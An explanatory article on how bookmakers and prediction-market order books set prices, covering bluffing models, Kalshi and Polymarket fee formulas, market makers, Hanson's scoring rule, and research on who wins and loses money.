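The Asian handicap odds implied the correct average loss, but the home-draw-away odds implied too small a loss because of favourite-longshot bias. Among bets with chances between 26% and 48%, home-draw-away bets still lost more on the less likely outcomes, while handicap bets did not. This partly addresses the earlier objection about extreme longshots.

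The bookmakers' knowledge of soccer can't explain the difference, because Hegarty and Whelan found it even when the same bookmakers set odds on the same games. They point instead to better-informed customers and stronger competition in the handicap market. These explanations can't be separated with the data, and they probably reinforce each other, since firms that welcome winners attract people who compare odds, which makes the firms compete. Retail firms now offer Asian handicaps too, but mostly follow the specialists' odds and add a larger margin.

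Grant and colleagues' data on 6,396 matches suggest that accepting skilled bettors does not by itself lead to low margins or unbiased odds. Pinnacle and SBOBet both accept skilled bettors, but Pinnacle's margin on home-draw-away bets was about 2%, while SBOBet's was 5% to 6%. Pinnacle's odds showed no clear bias, whereas SBOBet's were as biased as Ladbrokes'.

### Bluffing the bookmaker

Bettors can mislead a bookmaker that learns from their bets. Chicago Booth's *How Bookies Can Outwit Smart Bettors* describes a model by John Birge, Yifan Feng, Bora Keskin and Adam Schultz in which a well-informed bettor makes a few small bets on the wrong side to move the point spread, then bets heavily against the mistaken spread.

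The baseball example shows why this can be profitable. Suppose the teams are evenly matched and one bettor knows it. The bettor stakes $1,000 on the home team at 1.95 and $1,000 more at 1.85, with expected losses of $25 and $75. The bookmaker sees the same two bets as before, so it again moves its odds to 1.77 and 2.17 and raises the limit to $50,000. The bettor then stakes $50,000 on the visitors at 2.17, with an expected profit of $4,250, which far exceeds the $100 expected loss on the first two bets.

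In the model, the bookmaker that is fooled this way uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability after new evidence, but wrongly assumes that customers always bet on the side they believe in. Bluffing is especially cheap if limits start low and rise later, because the bettor can make the losing bets while limits are low and the winning one after they rise.

Birge and his co-authors propose an "inertial" policy. The bookmaker adjusts the point spread according to the difference between the number of bets on each side, but slowly enough that a bluff costs more in commission than it can gain. If the bookmaker in the example had moved the odds only to 1.92 and 1.98 after the two bets, backing the visitors would have lost 1% on average, and the bluff would have failed.

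A bookmaker that adjusts its odds slowly can lose money when the early bets are honest. If the home team really had a 55% chance, odds of 1.92 would still be too long, and a $50,000 bet at those odds would cost the bookmaker $2,800 on average. The bookmaker would therefore have to keep its limits low for longer. In the model, the spread still approaches the right value as more bets arrive.

The result is mathematical, and the researchers did not measure how often bettors bluff. Bluffing should be harder against a bookmaker that records each customer's bets, because the bookmaker can see when someone who backed the home team twice then stakes far more on the visitors. A bettor would need a second account to hide this.

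## How an open market produces a price

A bookmaker that learns from its customers' bets still decides how far to move its odds. On Kalshi and Betfair, participants post offers, the operator's software matches them, and the best remaining offers determine the price without anyone at the company deciding it.

### Inside an order book

An order book is the list of unfilled offers to buy and sell a contract at stated prices. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the home team wins tonight's baseball game, and traders have posted these offers:

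| Offer to buy Yes | Contracts | Offer to buy No | Contracts | Same as selling Yes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58¢ | 300 | 40¢ | 200 | 60¢ |
| 57¢ | 500 | 39¢ | 400 | 61¢ |
| 55¢ | 1,000 | 37¢ | 900 | 63¢ |

The order book doesn't need a separate list of sellers. Someone who buys No at 40 cents gains 60 cents if the home team loses and loses 40 cents if it wins, just like someone who sells Yes at 60 cents. Kalshi's *Orderbook Responses* gives this as the reason its data feed lists only offers to buy.

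The trader who posts an offer and waits is the maker, and the trader who accepts it is the taker. Here the best prices available to a taker are 60 cents to buy Yes and 58 cents to sell it, so the spread is two cents.

Suppose a maker has an open order for 200 No contracts at 40 cents, and a taker orders 100 Yes contracts at 60 cents. The software matches the taker's order with half of the maker's. The taker's $60 and the maker's $40 pay for 100 new contracts, and the exchange holds the $100 until the game ends.

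Some trades create no new contracts. If someone who owns a Yes contract sells it to the maker bidding 58 cents, the maker pays the seller 58 cents. If an owner of Yes and an owner of No both want to sell, the exchange can cancel the two contracts and divide the dollar it was holding between the two owners.

Suppose the taker wants 1,000 Yes contracts instead of 100. The order uses up all 200 at 60 cents ($120), then all 400 at 61 cents ($244), and takes the last 400 at 63 cents ($252). The total is $616, or 61.6 cents per contract, which is 1.6 cents more than the best price. To limit the extra cost, the taker can set a maximum price. With a limit of 61 cents, they would get 600 contracts at once, and the order for the other 400 would stay in the book as an offer to buy at 61 cents. The taker becomes a maker for that part of the order. Kalshi's *Fee Rounding* includes rules for this case.

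After the order for 1,000 contracts, the cheapest Yes costs 63 cents and the highest offer to buy it is still 58 cents, so the spread is five cents. A maker who thinks the buyer was guessing will offer to sell Yes at 60 or 61 cents again, and the price will fall back. A maker who suspects that the buyer knows about an injured pitcher will pay more for Yes and less for No, perhaps 61 cents and 37 cents, and the price will settle about three cents higher than before.

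This revision of offers replaces the bookmaker's decision about odds. A bookmaker's traders judge how much they can learn from a bet and choose one new price for everybody. In an order book, several market makers judge this separately, each risking their own money. If one keeps offering Yes at 60 cents when the others think it is worth 63, the others can buy until that offer is gone.

Prices can also move without any trade. When a team announces its line-up, makers can cancel their old offers and post new ones. Kalshi's *Fees* states that cancelling is free. The "price" on a website may be the last trade or the midpoint of the spread, and these can differ. Just after the large order, the last trade would be 63 cents and the midpoint 60.5 cents.

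### How the operator earns its money

An operator that charges a fee on each trade has its money before the game starts. Kalshi's basic formula for takers has been the same since at least 2022:

fee = 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P)

C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. In its filing with the regulator, Kalshi described the fee as a percentage of expected earnings, defined as the most the contract can earn multiplied by the implied probability of earning it. A Yes contract at 60 cents can earn 40 cents and has an implied probability of 60%, so its expected earnings are 24 cents, and 7% of that is 1.68 cents. The phrase "expected earnings" is a little misleading because it leaves out the 40% chance of losing 60 cents. At a fair price, the taker's expected profit before the fee is zero.

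In markets where Kalshi charges makers, they usually pay a quarter of the taker's rate, and only if someone accepts their offer. At those rates, a trade of 100 contracts at 60 cents earns Kalshi $1.68 from the taker and 42 cents from the maker, whichever team wins.

Other operators take a commission from the winner. According to InGame (2026), ProphetX takes 2% of net winnings, and FanDuel's prediction market takes 2% of a winner's payout. The operator's income can then depend slightly on the result, as Betfair's does in the earlier example of Germany against Italy. But the operator never loses money, so it doesn't need to predict the result or get rid of people who can.

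Such an operator mainly wants people to trade more. How Gambling Works, a newsletter on the betting industry, compares it to a poker room, which takes a cut of every pot whoever wins. An operator that also owns a trading firm is less independent of the results. The newsletter notes that a class-action lawsuit accuses Kalshi of misleading customers about whom they were betting against, because its affiliate, Kalshi Trading, takes the other side of some trades.

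This table shows the fees on 100 contracts at three prices, using the rates in force in late 2026:

| Who pays | At 10¢ | At 50¢ | At 90¢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi taker | $0.63 | $1.75 | $0.63 |
| Kalshi maker, where Kalshi charges one | $0.16 | $0.44 | $0.16 |
| Polymarket taker, sports and elections | $0.45 | $1.25 | $0.45 |
| Polymarket taker, economics and weather | $0.09 | $0.25 | $0.09 |
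| Polymarket maker | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Robinhood customer | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Robinhood, a stockbroker that passes its customers' orders to an exchange, charges a flat two cents per contract, which is 40% of the cost of a 5-cent longshot but only about 2% of the cost of a 95-cent favourite. Kalshi had the same problem when it charged makers in some markets a flat quarter of a cent. According to InGame, a maker buying contracts at one cent paid a quarter of the stake in fees, and the professional bettor Rufus Peabody complained that this made golf, where nearly every player is a longshot, unusually expensive. Kalshi then switched to a formula with the same shape as the one for takers.

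Polymarket's fee rates have changed often. In January 2026, it charged takers only in markets on 15-minute cryptocurrency price moves, according to its *Maker Rebates Program* (2026). By May, its rates were 0.03 for sports and 0.04 for politics, compared with Kalshi's 0.07. Its rates are now 0.05 for sports and elections, 0.01 for economics and most other politics, and zero for geopolitics. Its separate exchange for Americans charged 0.05 in every category as of InGame's September update.

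Polymarket also gives part of the takers' fees to makers. A maker needs $200,000 in weighted trading volume over 30 days to qualify for the standard rebate, according to Polymarket's *Maker Rebates*. A maker on the fourth tier receives $15 of every $100 in fees that takers paid to trade with them.

Exchanges favour makers because a posted offer is useful to everyone else and risky for the person who posts it. But Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*, reports that Kalshi, which had charged makers nothing on parlays, began charging them half the taker's rate in August 2026. Parlays of unrelated NFL games remained free for makers. These are the easiest to price because the chances can be multiplied, so two teams with chances of 60% and 50% will both win 30% of the time. A bet that a quarterback will throw for 300 yards and his team will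 win is harder to price because each outcome makes the other more likely. Tupikova reads the exemption as a way to attract makers where pricing is safest, just before the football season.

A taker pays for the spread as well as the fee. Someone who buys a 50% chance at 50 cents on Kalshi loses an average of 3.4% to the fee, compared with a loss of 4.5% at a bookmaker's odds of 1.91. But if the spread runs from 49 to 51 cents, the taker pays 52.75 cents including the fee and loses 5.2%, or 4.3% with Polymarket's lower fee. A one-cent difference in price can therefore determine whether an open market is cheaper than a bookmaker.

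### What professional market makers do

A market maker is a firm or person who regularly posts offers on both sides of a market. Suppose one thinks the home team has a 59% chance of winning and bids 58 cents each for 100 Yes contracts and 40 cents each for 100 No contracts. If takers accept both bids, the market maker pays $98 for contracts that will return $100 whoever wins. After Kalshi's maker fees of about 85 cents, it keeps about $1.15.

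Takers often accept only one side of the firm's quotes. If the firm has bought 100 Yes contracts at 58 cents and nothing else, it will make $42 or lose $58. To reduce the risk, it can lower its bid for Yes to 57 cents and raise its bid for No to 41. The No bid is equivalent to an offer to sell Yes at 59 cents, the lowest in the book, so the next buyer of Yes will probably trade with the firm. If the firm buys 100 No contracts this way, it will have paid $99 for contracts worth $100 and will make $1 whichever side wins.

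The firm needs a good initial estimate of the probability and has to keep it up to date, because whoever hears news first can accept its old offers, as the fraternity members did in the Jeff Bezos market. Makers therefore pay for fast data, cancel offers when something is about to happen, and post small amounts at a time.

These firms now do much of the work that a bookmaker's traders do. They estimate probabilities, add a charge for the risk, and take the other side of ordinary people's bets. How Gambling Works cites Alfonso Straffon's argument that this leaves no functional difference between the big market makers and a bookmaker. Someone who loses $100 to Susquehanna is no better off than someone who loses it to FanDuel. But a bookmaker sets the only price its customers see, while a market maker competes with everyone else in the same book. Any rival, including a customer, can take the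 next trade by offering one cent more. A market maker in the order book also can't lower one customer's limit, so it has to trade with whoever accepts its offer.

Exchanges reward market makers in several ways, because an empty order book earns no fees. *Betting Exchanges*, an early analysis of the business, argues that an exchange's long-run success depends mainly on liquidity, meaning how easily people can trade without moving the price. Kalshi (2024) told its regulator that it would pay set incentives to designated market makers that met its liquidity conditions. It excluded trades within the same firm, so a firm could not collect the money by trading with itself. How Gambling Works also lists faster technical access and dedicated support as benefits for market makers.

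Market making also ties up a lot of money, especially on longshots. Tupikova reports that volume reached $8.7 million around the public launch of parlays on Polymarket's American exchange in August 2026, and that takers had staked $1.2 million of it. Every trade has one maker and one taker, so if the volume counts each contract at its $1 face value, takers paid about 14 cents per contract on average and makers put up the other 86. This is a simpler explanation than Tupikova's, which is that professionals were posting prices for few ordinary customers.

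### A formula that always quotes a price

An order book needs a person on each side of every trade. The economist Robin Hanson designed an alternative, the logarithmic market scoring rule, in which anyone can buy contracts at prices set by a formula and a sponsor pays for any losses. It suits a company that wants a forecast, such as whether a project will finish on time, but has too few employees to keep an order book active.

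The formula keeps track of how many Yes and No shares it has sold. With Y Yes shares and N No shares, the total that traders have paid is the change, since the start, in this cost function:

C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, and the sponsor chooses the number b in advance. The price of the next small fraction of a Yes share is e^(Y/b) divided by the sum in the brackets. At the start, Y and N are both zero, so the price is 50 cents.

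If b = 100, C is 100 × ln 2, or $69.31, before anyone trades. If someone buys 50 Yes shares, C rises to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1), or $97.41. The buyer pays the difference of $28.09, about 56 cents per share, and the price moves from 50% to 62%. The price rises during the purchase, much as it does when a large order fills at successively higher prices in an order book.

The next table shows what happens if people keep buying Yes and the event then happens, so that each share pays $1:

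| Yes shares sold | Price of Yes | Total paid by traders | Sponsor's loss if Yes happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | $28.09 | $21.91 |
| 100 | 73% | $62.01 | $37.99 |
| 200 | 88% | $143.38 | $56.62 |
| 500 | 99% | $431.36 | $68.64 |

The sponsor's loss never exceeds $69.31, the value of C at the start, however many shares traders buy. Each extra share costs close to $1 once the price is near 100%, so buying more hardly adds to the loss. For a question with more than two possible answers, the limit is b times the natural logarithm of the number of answers, or about $230 for ten answers with b = 100.

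The rule is called a scoring rule because it pays traders according to the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who moves the price of Yes from 50% to 62% makes 100 × ln(0.6225/0.5), or $21.91, if Yes happens, and loses $28.09 if it doesn't. Traders do best on average by moving the price to the probability they believe and then stopping.

If the chance is 62%, the sponsor loses about $3 on average to the trader who moved the price there, which is what it pays for the information. The bookmaker in the earlier baseball example also paid skilled bettors to correct its odds, but it expected to earn the money back by accepting much larger bets at the corrected price. Hanson's sponsor wants only the forecast and doesn't plan to earn the money back.

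The formula moves the price just as far for a buyer who is guessing as for one who is informed. If the buyer of the 50 shares was wrong and the chance was 50% all along, a second trader can move the price back by buying 50 No shares for $21.91. On average, the second trader makes about $3 and the first loses the same amount. The sponsor collects $50 from the two traders and pays $50 to one of them, so it loses nothing.

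Choosing b is a compromise. With b = 1,000, buying 50 Yes shares moves the price only from 50% to 51.2%, so one careless employee can't distort the forecast. But the sponsor could lose up to $693, and someone with good information has to stake much more to correct the price.

### When few people are trading

In a thin market, makers post few offers, and those offers are far apart. InGame puts typical spreads at one to two cents for major sports and big political events, and at five to ten cents or more for obscure ones. With a ten-cent spread around a fair price of 50 cents, a taker on Kalshi pays 55 cents plus a fee of 1.73 cents and loses 11.9% on average, compared with 4.5% at a typical bookmaker.

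Makers have good reasons for the wide spread. When few people are trading on guesses, a larger share of the orders may come from people who know more than the maker, and Glosten and Milgrom's reasoning implies that the spread has to grow with that share. A maker may also wait hours for a taker on the other side. Estimating the chances in a minor match takes the same work whether the maker then trades ten contracts or ten thousand.

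*The Liquidity Advantage of the Quote-Driven Market* (Flepp, Nüesch and Franck, 2017) compared a bookmaker's odds with those on a betting exchange for 17,410 soccer matches around the world. The bookmaker offered better odds on matches where less than about £23,400 had traded on the exchange, and the exchange offered better odds on the rest. One would expect this if the bookmaker charges roughly the same margin on every match while an exchange becomes cheaper as more people use it.

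The threshold probably doesn't carry over to other markets. It depends on one bookmaker's margins and one exchange's fees and customers, from years before Kalshi and Polymarket began paying firms to post offers. Volume is also an indirect measure of liquidity, since it counts past trades rather than the offers a new customer could accept.

The result supports a common argument that bookmakers suit people who want a guaranteed price for a large or unusual bet. Oxera's *Economics of betting* (2018) makes a version of this argument. Exchanges run entirely online and have lower costs than bookmakers with high street shops, so they should offer better odds. But customers can bet only a limited amount immediately on an exchange, especially on less popular events, so someone with a large stake may prefer a shop.

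The baseball book at the start of this section offers 1,500 Yes contracts, which would cost $931. Someone who wanted to bet $5,000 could buy them all and still have more than $4,000 left. They could post an offer for more and wait, but they might never find a taker, and other traders would see that someone wanted a lot of Yes. A bookmaker could accept the whole $5,000 at the odds on its screen.

A bookmaker can also accept losses on obscure events if offering them keeps customers who bet on popular ones. A market maker has no such customers to keep, so it has to cover its costs in every market it enters.

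Not every customer can bet the full $5,000 at the bookmaker's price, however. A customer with a low stake factor could bet only a little of it, and the maximum on an obscure event is often low for everyone. An order book at least treats all customers alike. A market maker could also post the bookmaker's price, including the margin, on an exchange. If the bet is profitable for FanDuel at those odds, it looks profitable for Susquehanna too.

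This last point is weaker than it sounds, because the two firms face different customers. FanDuel can offer odds of 1.91 on a minor match because it will refuse most of the people who have studied the match. Anyone can accept Susquehanna's offer in a public order book, including the people FanDuel turned away, so Susquehanna needs a wider spread to break even on the same match. Recreational bettors get a better price from the bookmaker partly because it turns skilled bettors away.

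Open markets partly avoid the problem by asking market makers for prices only when someone wants to bet. On a day with 15 baseball games, there are more than 14 million possible parlays on the winners, and no firm could post offers for all of them. Kalshi instead lets a customer choose a combination and request a quote, and market makers can answer or ignore the request. With this system, parlays supplied almost half of Kalshi's volume in the third quarter of 2026, so an open market can handle bets that almost nobody else wants.

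Kalshi seems to want to extend this to other obscure questions. *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights* (Gouker, 2026) describes documents that Kalshi posted in November for markets that users could create on request, such as whether a particular concert will be cancelled or what the weather will be at a certain place and time. The user would then invite market makers to price the market. But someone who asks for a market on a particular concert may well know something the makers don't, so makers will probably charge for that risk or not quote a price at all.

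## Who pays for skilled traders on an open market

A market maker that quotes a price has to recover what it loses to better-informed traders, and the exchange doesn't share those losses. In the earlier example, two skilled bettors won an average of $101 from a bookmaker. If they had placed the same bets on Kalshi, the $101 would have come from the makers whose offers they accepted.

Makers could recover what they lose to skilled traders by widening their spreads, as the dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's model does, so that every taker pays a little more. On Kalshi, they seem to recover most of it from people who overpay for Yes contracts.

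### Markets where somebody may know the answer

Bartlett and O'Hara examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades in 478,167 markets, from the exchange's opening in July 2021 to March 2026. They could calculate what the maker gained or lost on each trade because Kalshi's records show which side the taker bought and how each market settled.

The study compared two kinds of market. "Single-name" markets are about one company or person, such as whether a chief executive will leave, and a few people may already know the answer. "Broad-based" markets are about things like inflation, interest rates or the price of Bitcoin, where hardly anyone has decisive private information. The main analysis left out sport and politics.

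Takers' orders moved prices more in single-name markets, and the prices rarely moved back. This is consistent with more of the orders coming from informed people. An order that merely used up the available offers would move the price only until makers posted new ones.

Spreads were slightly wider in single-name markets, but far too narrow to cover the risk. On average, takers paid about three cents more than the midpoint of the spread. At a price of 50 cents, that covers makers' losses only if no more than 6% of buyers know the result.

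Makers might therefore be expected to avoid single-name markets. Instead, they earned 1.91 cents per contract there, compared with 0.82 cents in broad-based markets.

### Where the 1.91 cents comes from

In single-name markets, makers won on 63.4% of contracts, with an average gain of 16.34 cents. They lost an average of 23.13 cents on the other 36.6%:

0.634 × 16.34 − 0.366 × 23.13 = 10.36 − 8.47 = 1.89 cents

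The unrounded result is 1.91 cents, which Bartlett and O'Hara divide into two parts. Winning more than half the time added 5.31 cents, and losing more on a bad contract than was gained on a good one cost 3.40 cents.

Frequent wins don't guarantee a profit, as the earlier example of backing favourites showed. Makers profited because takers paid too much for Yes. When takers paid between 40 and 50 cents for Yes in a single-name market, the event happened only 37% of the time. The typical single-name price was 4.5 percentage points too high, compared with 0.2 points for the typical broad-based price.

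The table shows makers' profits and losses in single-name markets, in millions of dollars before fees:

| What the taker bought | Event happened | Event didn't happen | Total for makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −8.31 | +18.22 | +9.91 |
| No | +6.65 | −11.97 | −5.32 |
| Both | −1.66 | +6.25 | +4.58 |

Takers who bought Yes lost $9.91 million as a group, or roughly seven cents per contract. Those who bought No gained $5.32 million, or nearly six cents per contract, and makers kept the difference, apart from a rounding error. So the people who pay for informed trading in these markets are mostly those who bet that an event will happen, and makers pass part of their money on to whoever correctly bets against it.

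Bartlett and O'Hara treat trades on the winning side as harmful to makers, but those trades come from lucky guessers as well as informed traders. If Yes is overpriced by several cents, someone who knows nothing and always buys No will also make money. How much of the $5.32 million went to people with better information therefore cannot be determined from the totals.

The calculation also ignores Kalshi's fees and assumes that makers hold every contract until it settles. That assumption seems reasonable, because makers on Polymarket held 92% of their positions to the end in markets about single events, according to its public records.

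### When the optimists aren't enough

Even in the Jeff Bezos market, where fraternity members traded on a tip, makers finished $29,274 ahead because so many other people bought Yes. They lost money, however, in a market on whether anyone from Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on the company's January 2026 earnings call. About three minutes into the call, one of Netflix's chief executives said "Warner Brothers", and the price of Yes jumped.

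Kalshi's rules required the exact phrase. Over the next 40 minutes, takers who understood this bought 210,000 No contracts, while other takers bought 71,000 Yes contracts. The price of Yes fell from about 90 cents to below 40, and makers lost $85,407 during the call. The winners needed only a live feed and a careful reading of the rules, not inside information.

Makers can sometimes predict such losses. Bartlett and O'Hara divided trading into $500 blocks and measured how one-sided the previous 20 blocks had been, using only prices between 30 and 70 cents. In single-name markets, makers earned an average of $41 on the next block when recent trading had been least one-sided and lost an average of $12 when it had been most one-sided. Broad-based markets showed no such relationship, because a run of Bitcoin buyers may only mean that Bitcoin has just gone up.

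Risk may explain why other traders don't sell Yes until the price is right. Selling Yes to every taker who wanted it, and never buying it, would have earned $9.91 million, more than twice what makers earned overall. But profits would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and the worst fifth of the markets all settled at Yes. Makers who also buy Yes from No takers own some contracts that pay off in those markets.

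The overpayment was close to zero until late 2024 and then grew as Kalshi did, so more trading hasn't removed it so far. Over the same period, makers' profit in single-name markets stayed between one and three cents per contract.

### Takers lose on Betfair too

Takers can lose money to makers even without informed trading. In Whelan's model of Betfair, bettors disagree about a team's chances but are right on average, as in the Manchester City example. Bettors with the strongest views accept the odds on the screen because they don't want to miss the bet, while those with milder views ask for better odds and wait. Many people whose estimates are near the average don't bet.

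The takers are therefore the people whose estimates are furthest from the truth, and, like Burnley's supporters, they lose most on longshots. If a taker backs an outcome with a 10% chance at odds that break even at 11%, the taker loses about 9% on average. The maker needs to win 89% of the time and wins 90%, so the maker earns about 1%. If the taker instead backs a 90% favourite at odds that break even at 91%, the taker loses about 1% and the maker earns about 11%.

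Whelan tested this with Betfair's records of more than 200,000 soccer matches from 2022 to 2024. The records list the available offers every second, so he could compare each trade with the offers just before it and tell who was the taker. These are average returns after Betfair's 2% commission on bets placed just before kick-off:

| Type of bet | Bets | Takers | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win, draw or away win | 902,568 | −2.5% | +0.6% |
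| Total goals | 2,088,032 | −2.2% | +2.0% |

Takers lost more on bets that were less likely to win, as the model predicts, while makers roughly broke even on most bets. Whelan chose the amount of disagreement in the model to match the data, so the close fit is weaker evidence for the model than it would otherwise be. The comparison of makers and takers doesn't depend on that choice.

The makers' 0.6% is also hard to earn. It comes only from accepted offers, and a new maker's bad offers may be accepted at once while the good ones wait behind others in the queue.

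The pattern does not hold late in matches. Takers who backed the least likely outcomes 105 minutes after kick-off, about the 87th minute of play, lost about 70% of their stakes. Makers who ended up with longshots lost almost as much. Takers who backed strong favourites in the second half made small profits. By then, returns depended much more on whether bettors held the longshot than on whether they were makers or takers.

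Whelan suggests that people overestimate the chance of a late comeback, perhaps because they bet quickly while watching the game. In 2012, the economist Lionel Page found similar losses in the last 15 minutes of American games on InTrade, an earlier prediction market.

### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

On Kalshi, makers lose money on longshots even before the final minutes. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, recording prices up to ten days before each market closed. People who paid ten cents or less lost more than 60% of their money. The average return was −31.46% for takers, after fees, and −9.64% for makers.

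These averages count every contract equally, however little it cost, so they can be negative overall even though makers and takers only exchange money with each other before fees. Suppose one trader buys Yes at 5 cents and another buys No at 95 cents, and the event happens 3% of the time. The Yes buyer loses an average of two cents, or 40%, and the No buyer gains the same two cents, or 2.1%. The average of the two returns is −19%, although the gain and loss cancel out. The figures show how bad cheap contracts are as investments, but they are a poor guide to what the average dollar lost.

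Disagreement alone can't explain why makers lost on cheap contracts, because in that model the maker always gets a good price. Bürgi and colleagues could match the data only by assuming that people also overestimate small chances. The error doesn't need to be large. In their preferred version, the average trader thinks a 10% chance is 13.6%.

Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%, often within days. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that larger investors hadn't competed this profit away because the markets were small, individual results varied enormously, and nobody had yet published the pattern. Their data stop just before Kalshi began charging makers and include only the first few months of its sports contracts.

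Becker (2025) calls takers' overpayment for Yes contracts an "optimism tax" and finds it strongest in sport and entertainment. Davis-Diver reports in The American Prospect that Kalshi's takers lost an average of 1.12% per trade and its makers gained 1.12%. Takers came out ahead in Kalshi's early days, before it had institutional market makers.

That reversal could be due to professionals being better at taking money from the public or to takers being more optimistic, because better makers and more optimistic takers arrived at almost the same time. Susquehanna became Kalshi's first institutional market maker in April 2024, and the election and then sport brought in many new customers over the following year.

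### Who ends up with the money

Kalshi doesn't publish results by account, but Polymarket's trades are public. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, covers 588 million of them, worth $67 billion. Accounts that made money tended to post offers and wait, while those that lost money tended to accept other people's offers.

The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, reports from an earlier version of the paper that 70.8% of users had lost money, so this group is about 0.3% of all users. Press reports often mistakenly describe it as the top 1% of all users.

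Some of this concentration would exist without any skill, because a few accounts trade far more than the rest, and the lucky ones among them will have most of the profits. Researchers at London Business School and Yale tried to separate skill from luck across 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. According to crypto.news, they randomly switched the direction of each account's past trades 10,000 times and checked whether its real record was better than the random ones. Only 3.14% of all accounts, and only 12% of the top earners, passed as skilled winners. Skilled traders and market makers together took just over 30% of all gains.

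So a large share of the losers' money goes to people who were probably lucky. Insiders seem to take only a small share. *Who Aggregates Information?* cites Akey and colleagues, who examined how the biggest winners trade and concluded that insider trading is unlikely to explain their returns.

Some of the winners are people whom bookmakers have restricted. The professional bettors Isaac Rose-Berman and Canzhi Ye told Jordan Bender, an analyst at the investment bank Citizens, that they were moving more of their betting offshore or to prediction markets, according to InGame. They also liked being able to act as market makers on prediction markets, which Rose-Berman said let professionals "capture that retail flow", meaning the bets of ordinary customers.

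### "There is no house"

Kalshi contrasts itself with casinos on its website: "With Kalshi, there is no house." Its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company has no incentive for customers to lose and doesn't ban winners. This is mostly right about how the exchange itself makes money, because its fees don't depend on who wins.

The main exception is Kalshi's trading affiliate, Kalshi Trading. Davis-Diver also points to the terms Kalshi offers outside market makers, including fee discounts, a share of fee revenue, and a tool that cancels their orders if their connection fails. Kalshi says in its membership agreement that such tools may give market makers an advantage over other members.

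"No house" also suggests, much less accurately, that customers are betting against people like themselves. On Polymarket, 1% of maker addresses account for 84.1% of maker volume, according to *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026). The true concentration may be higher, since one firm can use many addresses. Kalshi may once have been less concentrated. In 2025, it said that big institutions supplied only about 5% of matched bids and more than 2,000 smaller makers supplied the rest.

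Bookmakers have since become market makers too. Flutter, which owns FanDuel, reported $6 million in revenue from market making on prediction markets in the second quarter of 2026, and expected $50 million for the year. A bettor who leaves FanDuel for a prediction market may therefore still be betting against FanDuel's parent company, for example when buying a parlay. DraftKings says it makes markets on three exchanges at a profit. Its chief executive, Jason Robins, has called the business "peer-to-Wall Street", though DraftKings also competes with Kalshi for customers.

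*Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (Roosevelt Institute, 2026) gives the largest published estimate of what these makers have earned. It calculates that takers lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026, including $371.6 million on sport, on more than $32 billion of total volume. The institute treats all takers as ordinary users, but some are professionals. Any money the professionals made reduces the total, so ordinary takers may have lost more. Ordinary people also post offers, so some of the makers' gains belong to them.

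The loss is about 1.8 cents per dollar of volume, and would be higher per dollar staked if the volume figure counts each contract at its $1 face value. An exchange with no house can thus still have firms that profit from the average customer, as a bookmaker does, though these firms have to compete with each other on price.

### Do casual users lose more than at a sportsbook?

The Roosevelt Institute also says that ordinary users seem to do worse on prediction markets than in traditional gambling. Many articles make this claim, and most of the numbers come from an analysis of Juice Reel data by Bender, the Citizens analyst. Juice Reel is an app that tracks people's bets by connecting to their sportsbook and prediction market accounts.

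His first report, early in 2026, found that the bottom quarter of prediction market users lost about 28 cents per dollar in their first three months, compared with 11 cents on sites like FanDuel and DraftKings. Kalshi called this "flat-out wrong" and accused Juice Reel of extortion, then withdrew the accusation within hours, according to Slashdot's *Kalshi Claims 'Extortion,' Then Recants in Feud Over User Losses*. Juice Reel stood by its numbers.

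A second report covered July 2025 to mid-March 2026. Hello Rookie's *Prediction Market Users Are Losing More Money Than Sports Bettors* gives these median returns:

| Group | Prediction markets | Sportsbooks |
|---|---|---|
| All users | −8% | −5% |
| Users who traded or bet less than $100 | −26.8% | −29.3% |
| Users who traded or bet more than $500,000 | +2.6% | −0.6% |
| People who used both | −6% | +1% |

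The smallest customers, who are the most clearly casual, did slightly worse at sportsbooks than on prediction markets. The overall gap therefore doesn't show that casual users lose more on prediction markets. Kalshi declined to publish its own figure for users' losses and said only that estimates range from 1% to 7%.

Comparing the results of people who used both sportsbooks and prediction markets holds the bettor constant, but these people weren't typical. They made 1% at sportsbooks, where the median customer lost 5%. They may have been comparing odds or collecting bonuses. Bender thought they might be low-quality customers for a sportsbook, which often means customers who win. They may also have made different kinds of bets on each platform.

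The kind of bet greatly affects these statistics, even when the price is fair. If a group of people each buy ten 5-cent contracts on unrelated events with a 5% chance of happening, about 60% of them will lose everything. The median return is therefore −100%, although the group breaks even.

The figures for the bottom quarter have the same weakness. If people each make 25 fair bets, the unluckiest quarter will lose about 25% on average when each bet has an even chance of winning, and about 49% when each has a 20% chance. Bender's 28 cents and 11 cents could therefore partly reflect a taste for longer odds on prediction markets. The data may also not represent ordinary customers, because Finance Magnates' *Only $500K+ Traders Make Money on Prediction Markets, Report Finds* points out that they lean towards more active users.

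Prediction markets and bookmakers have similar shares of customers who lose. In the early version of Akey and colleagues' paper, about 71% of Polymarket users had lost money. Kalshi has said that nearly three times as many of its users lose money as make it, which is about 74%. In the British regulator's data, about 75% of active bookmaker accounts were not in profit. These numbers cover different countries and periods, and they don't measure how much people lost.

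Bettors can also lose money faster where bets cost less. O'Boyle (2026), in *Prediction Market Parlays Have Lower Margins Than Sportsbooks*, describes a May 2026 Citizens note which found that parlays cost less on prediction markets but that buyers used up their money faster. Kalshi called the research misleading. Both findings could be true if people bet more often on prediction markets. Someone who stakes $100 once with an expected loss of 10% loses $10 on average. Someone who stakes $100 with an expected loss of 5%, then stakes whatever comes back three more times at the same rate, loses about $18.50 on average.

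## Limits and charges that open markets place on skilled traders

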